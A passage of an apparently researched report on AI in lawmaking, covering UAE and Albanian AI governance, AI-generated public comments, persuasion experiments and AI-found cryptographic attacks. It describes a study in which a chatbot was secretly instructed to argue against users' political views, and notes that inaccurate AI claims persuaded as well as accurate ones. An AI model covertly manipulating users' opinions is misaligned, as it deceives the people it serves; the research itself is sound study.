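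The system may have been unfinished after 19 months because it had to connect the records of courts, ministries and seven emirates, which would take time under any government. Political opposition is unlikely to be the cause, since the Cabinet itself ordered the system.

The UAE was also changing its laws quickly before it had the office. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports Al Hammadi's statement in Davos that the country had changed 90 percent of its laws in four years. Most of that period came before April 2025. Some of the changes may have been small, but a government that can revise nearly all its laws in four years does not need AI to overcome resistance, so AI would mainly save its lawyers' time.

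Self-driving vehicles are the closest the UAE's programme has come to a sensitive technology. They can kill people, though they are less dangerous than reactors. A separate government body, the "legislation lab", lets companies test new technologies that existing law obstructs or does not cover. Al Bayan reports that self-driving vehicles passed these tests and now operate commercially, while the Cabinet is still preparing a decision to regulate them. The vehicles got onto the roads because the government can easily make exceptions. Al Hammadi did not say that AI was drafting the Cabinet's decision.

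In December 2026 the UAE adopted a decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending the separate law that governs each body, according to *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026). AI may analyse and recommend, but it may not exercise a body's discretionary powers, and using it does not count as delegating those powers. Federal bodies must also tell people if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision that affects them legally.

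The decree-law settles two issues that American law leaves largely open: whether an agency may let AI decide and whether it must disclose that it used AI. But the duty to disclose protects people affected by particular decisions, such as the refusal of a licence, and may not cover the drafting of a general law. The Cabinet will also write the detailed regulations, so the ministers promoting AI will decide how tightly to restrict it.

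### Diella, the AI "minister"

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot, would join his cabinet. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the country's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. As minister, it was supposed to assess every bid for a public contract, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption", as Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports. He said that the power to award contracts would move from the ministries to Diella "step-by-step". According to Firstpost, the government did not disclose how much human oversight there would be.

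Diella is probably not a minister in the legal sense. Gadget Review points to Article 103 of the constitution, which requires ministers to be adult Albanian citizens. President Bajram Begaj's decree avoided the problem by giving Rama direct responsibility for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025). But Rama cannot review every tender himself, so a company that lost a contract might still struggle to find an official who could explain why.

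Opposition politicians appealed the decree to the Constitutional Court. Their leader, Sali Berisha, asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" The French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia also worried about accountability, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*. He argued that if people assume a machine has no biases, they will stop debating its answers and submit to them. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the appeal.

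These objections are hard to satisfy together. Making Rama responsible reassures people who fear that nobody will be accountable for Diella. But it gives the opposition another reason to worry, because a prime minister who controls it could gain influence over contracts that individual ministries used to award.

A year after the announcement, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Whatever the outcome, the case points to a weakness in Rama's argument that an AI system would be immune to bribes, because people still write the requirements it applies. If an official requires an airport scanner to have a feature that only one company offers, Diella could score every bid correctly and still give the contract to the company the official favours.

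Later that month Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Progress on those goals would be harder to measure than success at keeping tenders free of corruption. There is also little public evidence of how Diella has affected procurement, and it is unclear whether it has decided any contracts.

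AI may have had more influence on Albanian law through a much less publicized project to bring the country's legislation into line with European Union law, which Albania must do to join the EU. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) reports that the government has used AI to help translate and adapt the texts. Unlike Diella's job, this work could involve sensitive technologies, because EU law covers aviation, chemicals and nuclear safety. But the EU has already decided most of the content. Albania would have had to adopt these rules even without AI, though perhaps more slowly, and the European Commission checks the result before the country can join.

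### How much depends on the political system

The number of veto points greatly affects how much time an AI drafter can save. In the rough calculation for the US Transportation Department, a major rule took 913 days, including 240 for two White House reviews and the comment period. To save 70 percent, the department would have to do everything else in about 34 days, including the engineering analysis and the answers to comments. Most of that limit is political, since Congress and the president could shorten the reviews and comment period.

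The UAE's constitution requires no public comment period. Under it, new laws normally take effect a month after publication, but a law can set a different date. A 70 percent time saving is therefore possible in principle if research and drafting now take up most of the time. The Cabinet gave no breakdown when it announced the figure. If a bill spends half its time waiting for ministers or rulers to agree, even an instant draft would save no more than 50 percent.

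Veto points also help expose mistakes. In the United States, lawsuits exposed both the health department's missing studies and DOGE's ChatGPT prompt. If an AI system in the UAE based a draft law on a court ruling that did not exist, the secretariat's specialists would be most likely to catch it. They have good reason to look, because the rulers do not want defective laws. But they would be checking a text that their superiors want quickly, and if they missed an error, outsiders would have fewer ways to force a correction.

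Supporters of the Emirati approach could reply that a government that can change a law in weeks can also fix one in weeks. This is an advantage over the American system, where a court may leave a flawed rule in force for months while the agency rewrites it. But it helps only if the government learns of the mistake and is willing to admit it. An incorrect licensing fee may do little harm in a few weeks, but an error in a rule on reactor cooling or aircraft maintenance could cause an accident before anyone notices it.

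Albania has more people who can oppose the government than the UAE does, and they focused on Diella's title and who would control the system. Those are easier targets than a paragraph that an LLM drafted for a civil servant, because Rama announced Diella publicly and put it in a presidential decree. A government that wanted to avoid a similar dispute could give AI the same work without the title. The opposition might then have nothing to challenge until a losing bidder sued, and the bidder might not know that AI had scored the bids.

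The UAE will provide better evidence once officials start using its system. The government could publish how long laws take to pass and how often it corrects them within a year of issuing them, for the years before and after the system arrives. If laws pass much faster and need no more corrections, the American delays would look mainly political. If corrections rise sharply, the need to check the model's work would limit even a government with few veto points.

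## AI-written comments, letters and political persuasion

Outsiders have few chances to influence a law in the UAE but many in the United States, where anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule. One person with an LLM can now write a thousand comments in an afternoon. LLMs can also change people's opinions, and those people may then press their new views on officials. In both ways, AI could influence officials who never use it themselves.

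### Why ten thousand comments can count as one

An agency must answer the significant points raised in public comments, and repetition does not make a point more significant. If the Transportation Department proposed the ten-year pipeline inspections imagined earlier, it could answer 10,000 bare objections in one paragraph. But if a retired engineer sent data showing that a common weld starts to crack after seven years, the department would have to address the data or risk losing in court.

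The best-known flood of comments came before LLMs could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of comments at 25 million. The New York Attorney General, whose office counted more than 22 million, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many under the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old college student who wanted to keep the rules had submitted another 7.7 million, using software that invented names and addresses.

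The 18 million fake comments did not visibly change the outcome. The FCC's chairman had announced his plan for the repeal in April 2017, and the commission adopted it in December by three votes to two, along party lines. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it. But the court found that the FCC had failed to consider the danger to public safety, which Santa Clara County in California and others had raised in detailed comments.

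### How volume can still matter

A flood of comments can delay a rule, because someone has to find the useful letters, such as one from an engineer, among 10,000 others. Form letters are fairly easy to handle, since software can group nearly identical texts. An LLM can reword each letter so that fewer match, but the reworded letters still make the same point, and software that sorts comments by argument can group them.

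A campaign that wanted to slow an agency down would do better to send many different technical objections. If an LLM produced 500 and each took two hours to check, one analyst would need 1,000 hours, or about half a year, to check them all. The agency may dismiss objections that lack support, but someone must first check whether the studies they cite exist.

Delay protects whatever rule is already in force. The federal government is mostly trying to remove rules, so the tactic could help an environmental group defend an old safety standard as well as a company resist a new one. The same tools help people who have substantive comments to make. A town near a planned reactor could have taken a minute with an LLM to find the pages on emergency zones in the NRC's long licensing proposal.

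Comments can also give political cover to an official who already wants to abandon a proposal, because 20,000 emails make it easier to point to public opposition. Such emails would not change the official's mind, but they might affect the decision by making it less politically risky.

Boards whose members are elected, or answer to elected officials, face more direct pressure. Members have good reason to care how many constituents are angry, and they can take that number into account even when they have a duty to answer arguments. They can also vote no, which is harder to challenge in court than a new rule.

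### The South Coast vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and the rules set targets for heat pumps of 30 percent of sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

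Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. An ordinary agenda item draws fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer the Los Angeles Times when it asked who had paid. In a sponsored magazine article, he said the platform "made the ultimate difference".

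The district's staff became suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written, and several messages in different people's names had come from the same CiviClick address. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

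Those three replies are good evidence that some of the messages were unauthorised, but weak evidence of how many. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample was probably not random, because someone who discovers a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who sent one and forgot about it.

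It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Government Technology ran the Los Angeles Times investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the campaign had used any AI, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club adviser doubted the denial and called for a formal investigation. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. That works out at one email for every 25 people contacted, a rate that ordinary outreach might achieve without AI.

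Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. With a margin of seven to five, they would not have needed much influence. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and two would have passed the rules. But the board had several other reasons to hesitate:

- The US Attorney for the region had warned it, in the weeks before the vote, that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.
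- A federal appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count.
- About 250 people took part in the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades.

Neither article quotes any of the seven members who voted no explaining why. Klink had a commercial interest in claiming victory, and supporters of the rules had an interest in blaming fraud. The emails may have contributed to the result, but nobody has shown that the rules would have passed without them.

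### California's response

The case nonetheless helped change a law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the emails as apparently AI-generated in *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. A coalition of counties and cities told the committee that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026.

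Under the new law, an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" with a right to comment on state rules or address public meetings. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). This exception matters to people who may find it hard to take part without help, including people with disabilities.

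If Clevinger is telling the truth, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast campaign, because it covers only impersonation that involves AI. The ban will also be hard to enforce. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee describes those as tools for checking audio, images and video, which would be little help with an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct genuine participation without doing much about fraud.

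Verifying who sent a comment would deal with impersonation whether or not AI was involved. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. But each extra step discourages some real people from commenting, and a worker reporting a safety problem at a chemical plant may have good reason to stay anonymous.

### Letters to state legislators

Officials could tell real letters from fake ones by their style only if AI wrote noticeably worse than people. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this on American state legislators. They had people write advocacy letters on six issues, then had GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, write hundreds more using those letters as examples. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 legislators and recorded who replied.

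On three of the issues, the difference in reply rates was too small to distinguish from chance. On the other three, legislators replied less often to GPT-3's letters, but only by about two percentage points on average. GPT-3 was far weaker than any leading model of 2026, so letters written by those models probably lack whatever clues gave GPT-3's away.

A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer it, but not that the letter affected a vote. In many offices, staff write the replies. Still, a reply can reveal how easily officials mistake a campaign for their constituents. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails in favour of a proposed gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had never written to them. Takemura recounts that CiviClick had worked on that campaign too.

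### How agencies use AI to sort comments

Agencies have turned to AI to cope with the volume of public comments. At least seven federal agencies report using it to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Society of Environmental Journalists notes that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to group comments and detect whether they are favourable. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an LLM labelled comments on one proposed rule by topic, sentiment and intent, such as a question or a suggestion, and wrote first drafts of summaries. Policy experts chose most of the topics. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* lists the project as retired.

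Sorting comments by topic is useful because it sends those about welds to someone who understands welds. Sorting by sentiment is less useful and could mislead. A comment might say, "I strongly support this rule, but the valve in section 4 will jam below freezing." Software that looks for approval would file it with the supporters, although the agency only has to answer the point about the valve.

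Summaries carry a greater legal risk, because the official who decides may read nothing else. The federal appeals court in Washington has said that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. That warning predates LLMs, but a judge could also apply it to a summary written by a model. An agency could reduce the risk by having staff read a random sample of the comments in full and check whether the summary missed any important points.

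### What DOCKET measures

The best evidence on what comments achieve comes from DOCKET, a dataset that Spangher and colleagues assembled from 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules at 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used LLMs to break each rule into requirements and each comment into claims, then matched the claims to the requirements they addressed and to the agency's answers. Human checkers accepted 95 percent of a sample of the labels.

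The results support the view that the content of comments matters more than their number. When an agency changed a requirement between the proposal and the final rule, about 11 percent of the matched comments on it had wording that went directly into the new text. For requirements the agency added, the figure was 26 percent. About 30 percent of comments were technical, such as those that cited a statute or addressed a specific provision.

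These percentages cover only requirements that changed or were new, and most of the proposed requirements that survived were unchanged. Shared wording does not prove that the comment caused the change, since the agency might have been planning it already. Still, an agency that borrows a commenter's phrase has probably read the comment, or at least a summary of it.

Spangher and colleagues also used the dataset to build a test called DOCKETBench. It gives an LLM a real proposed rule, asks how the rule should change, and compares the answer with what people wrote at the time. The test contains 558 sets of proposals and comments, and they ran it on five models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 was the strongest. Depending on the model, only 18 to 30 percent of the basic models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made, but 65 to 80 percent of their stylistic features matched those of real comments.

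The models also argued about different things than people did. About 60 percent of the claims in GPT-5 mini's comments concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent in the human comments. Personal experience was almost absent from the AI-written comments. Only 5 percent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions. Telling a model to write as a union made it produce many more claims but hardly changed the arguments it used.

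A model with a low score may still write good comments. More than half of the models' claims made a new point about a topic that real commenters had raised, and some of those points may have been good. The team also ran the GPT-5 models on a low reasoning setting, and the newest models of late 2026 might score better. Giving GPT-5 facts from other comments raised its share of matching claims from 18 to 25 percent, so part of the problem is probably missing information.

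The test shows why an agency should not ask an LLM to stand in for the public. An official who used one to predict the public's reaction to a pipeline rule would get a list of procedural amendments and little sign that anyone was angry. Spangher and colleagues suspect that a tool for summarising comments would have the same bias and give the agency "what the median lawyer would have said". That is plausible, but they tested models on writing comments, not summarising them. A summariser would work from the workers' actual letters and might do better.

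### Whether AI can change minds

AI could also influence policy by persuading people instead of impersonating them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

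The AI was compared with skilled human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. Some came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
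|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to the length and speed of a human typist, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had given them false information.

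In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

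These participants had agreed to a long conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

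Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hints shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

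The hints failed partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the secret version had seen it mentioned, so the team added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. By the end, 40 percent still had not seen a mention. Rarity does not fully explain the failure, though, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A typical hint was 54 words long, in a conversation about something else. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

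Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions. A determined company might shift opinion more by training the bias into the model or slanting the sources it consults. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. On the other hand, few people have firm views on basic income, and opinions on a more familiar and divisive issue would probably be harder to change.

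### From a changed opinion to a changed rule

Both persuasion studies found that an open conversation with an AI system can change a person's opinion. For the new opinion to change a rule through public pressure, the person must stay convinced long enough to act on it, such as by writing a comment or voting. An official must then notice and have both the power and the wish to act, and the new rule must get through White House review and the courts.

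A chatbot campaign that contacts many people may still produce few comments. Suppose a group wants more frequent pipeline inspections and contacts 100,000 people, 5 percent of whom agree to talk with its chatbot. If the conversations work as well as the open ones in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, they create about 1,050 new supporters. If one in 20 of those supporters writes to the Transportation Department immediately, the department receives about 52 comments. If the group waits months for the department to publish its proposal, and only 14 percent of the effect remains, as in the British follow-up, the department receives about seven. The comments may all make the same point, which the department can answer once.

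Finding people who already agree and making it easy for them to write is a more efficient way to produce comments than persuading people, and CiviClick says this is what it did. Persuasion makes more sense in an election, because a vote needs no supporting argument. If 5 percent of voters had a conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, the overall result would move by only about one point. That could decide a close race, and the winner would appoint the people who run the agencies. But several years and many other issues would separate the conversations from any particular rule.

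Persuasion might influence policy more when aimed at officials than at the public. It was hard to get people to pay attention to the chatbot in the American experiment, but rule writers read arguments as part of their job. One detailed comment, or one conversation with a chatbot that an official uses for research, could reach the person who decides what the draft contains. A large number of claims impressed the British volunteers and might also impress an official with a deadline.

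Officials may be harder to persuade because they often know the subject, have colleagues who can check a claim, and work for political leaders who have already chosen a direction. An official who accepted a false claim would also have to defend it in the administrative record. In the British experiments, however, knowledge reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only modestly, from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue to 5.4 among those who knew more.

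The two persuasion experiments tested members of the British public and American voters, not officials with regulatory power. The legislators who received GPT-3's letters write statutes rather than agency rules, and that experiment measured their replies, not their decisions. A more direct test would give experienced rule writers the same proposal with different sets of comments, some written by people and some by an LLM, and compare the changes they recommend. The test would need to include false claims and a realistic deadline, because officials with plenty of time to check each source would be harder to mislead than officials working under normal time pressure.

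## AI findings in cryptography and the move to new encryption standards

A program that recovers a secret key is much harder for an official to dispute than a persuasive comment. In 2026, AI systems began to produce findings of this kind about encryption. One led the designers of a proposed US standard to abandon it. Others, still secret, led US agencies to press for a faster move to new encryption methods.

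### What encryption standards do

Two computers must use the same method to exchange encrypted messages, and few organisations can judge for themselves whether a method is secure. Governments therefore choose methods for their own use and publish them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sets the standards for civilian federal systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, sets the requirements for classified and military networks. Private companies can mostly ignore NIST's standards, but many follow them to sell to the government and to make their products work with everyone else's.

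When someone opens a bank's website, a cryptographic digital signature shows that the site belongs to the bank. Key establishment then lets the two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel, as Infosecurity Magazine explains. Most systems have long used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography for both tasks. These methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography instead relies on problems that researchers believe are hard for both kinds of computer.

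Secrets that must be kept for decades are already at risk, because a foreign intelligence service can record encrypted traffic now and read it once it has a quantum computer. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* calls this by its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because being able to forge a 2026 login in 2040 would be of little use.

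NIST chooses new methods through open contests. Teams submit designs, and anyone may try to break them over several rounds lasting years. The first post-quantum standards, published in 2024, include ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

NIST usually deprecates an old method before disallowing it. People may still use a deprecated method, but they accept some risk. NIST staff published the final timetable for the post-quantum switch on October 27, 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

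### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on June 22, 2026. (The White House website first labelled it 14409, and some reports still use that number.) The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The previous target, which President Biden set in 2022, was 2035. NIST's October timetable would still let less important systems keep the old methods until 2035.

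The deadlines for agencies needed only guidance from the White House budget office, but the deadline for contractors has to go through rulemaking. The order gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days to propose that contractors comply by the end of 2030. Companies can then comment on the proposal and try to weaken or delay it.

The order justifies the hurry by citing the prospect of large quantum computers and the risk that adversaries are collecting data now to decrypt later. It does not mention AI. Some officials may still have had AI in mind, since Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its first major cryptography results, which it published five weeks after the order. But the more serious of those results weakened a post-quantum design, which would have been a reason for caution about the new encryption methods.

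The government had already committed to post-quantum cryptography in its Cyber Strategy of March 2026, and a Senate committee had drafted a faster schedule for the Defense Department, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. France's cybersecurity agency had announced that it would stop certifying products without quantum-safe encryption from 2027. The June order would almost certainly have come without any contribution from AI.

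### How HAWK fell

An international team that included researchers at Leiden University entered HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in NIST's contest for additional post-quantum signatures (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). HAWK reached the third round after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective key size.

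Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model read the published research, tested ideas and checked each other's work. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The one researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

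The damage depended on the size of the key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 test cases in a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to break. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026), which would still take about ten trillion years at a trillion operations a second.

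The attack still ended HAWK's chances, because it left HAWK-512 below NIST's lowest security level, which corresponds to about 2¹⁴³ operations. The designers could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but much of HAWK's appeal was its small size. They withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Qtonic Quantum puts the interval at 17 hours and points out that the designers had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check it.

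The designers gave up a scheme they had spent years on, so NIST did not have to decide anything, and there was no vote, comment period or lawsuit. The AI's contribution is also unusually clear, since the finding came mostly from the model.

People might eventually have broken HAWK without AI. They broke SIKE, an earlier candidate, late in NIST's process with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. A separate team attacked HAWK by a different route at about the same time, but it also used an AI model, GPT-5.6. Human reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, and they might have kept missing it until NIST had standardized HAWK and companies had built it into products.

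### Why a working attack persuades

In February 2023, someone on NIST's public forum for post-quantum cryptography asked about a hypothetical AI threat. The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan suggested looking at how ChatGPT played chess, which he found "somewhat underwhelming" (Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*). He also pointed out that if no fast way to solve a problem exists, even a future AI cannot find one.

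The chess comparison has not held up, but a standards body could have done little with the warning in 2023 even if it had believed it. AI might find a flaw in any scheme, so that possibility alone gives NIST no reason to drop one candidate and keep another. The 2026 attack showed which scheme was weak and by how much.

The attack was also easy to check. A sceptic could generate a new HAWK-256 key, run Anthropic's code and see whether it recovered the key. This removes most of the problem of hallucination, because an invented attack fails the first time someone runs it, whereas an invented study cited in a preamble can go unnoticed for months if nobody looks it up. For the same reason, Anthropic's commercial interest in showing what its model could do did not matter.

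Findings take far longer to confirm when the attack can't be run. Mythos also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, though the full cipher is unaffected. Nobody can run that attack because it needs an impossible amount of data. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. The Transportation Department's experts would have the same difficulty checking a stream of drafts produced in 20 minutes each.

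Computer-checked proofs can reduce the human work of checking AI findings. For its next set of results, Anthropic wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem matches its description and decide how much it matters for systems in use.

### The lattice results of November 30

An internal Claude model produced results on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic gave them to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. The main finding was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some problems on structured lattices, which these NIST standards use because they make encryption faster and keys smaller.

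The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. CIRG concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best known attacks, which are already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number much larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

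The result matters because one way of enlarging a structured lattice adds much less protection against the new attack than cryptographers had expected. They had believed that the difficulty of an attack would rise extremely fast as the lattice grew. If someone greatly reduces the computation the new attack needs, designers may not be able to restore security just by using bigger keys of that kind. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards in practice. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit.

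One might conclude that agencies should wait before adopting ML-KEM. CIRG recommended the opposite, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advised users to

- choose the highest security level their application can support,
- combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and
- build systems in which they can replace one method quickly.

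It also urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, including less efficient ones. Following that advice would change policy more than the attack did.

On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards. The AI finding was correct and important, but it did not change the standards. The proof established what the attack could do in theory. CIRG then used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would require, and that estimate gave NIST no reason to withdraw any standard.

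### The discoveries that remain secret

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster upgrade to new encryption standards. They did not name the affected methods or describe the discoveries.

The NSA's warning probably did not refer to the lattice results, although many readers assumed it did. The agency mentioned several companies, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several older methods not approved for those systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not say that anyone had broken them. It had already set a January 1 deadline for these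 systems, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), so the warning added urgency to an existing plan.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the undisclosed details. Security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that a widely used elliptic curve was broken, though cryptographers may call a method broken when it is only weaker than promised. Another specialist suspected the same because of the methods listed in the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into it. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

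NIST's statement did not settle the matter, because its confidence covered only the research that Anthropic had reported. But NIST did change its position on timing, telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. It cited rapid advances in quantum computing and in "SI" (super intelligence), the administration's term for AI. Soghoian notes that NIST also plans to release a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old methods. NIST issued a draft of the previous timetable in 2024, took almost two years to make it final, and announced the revision 37 days later.

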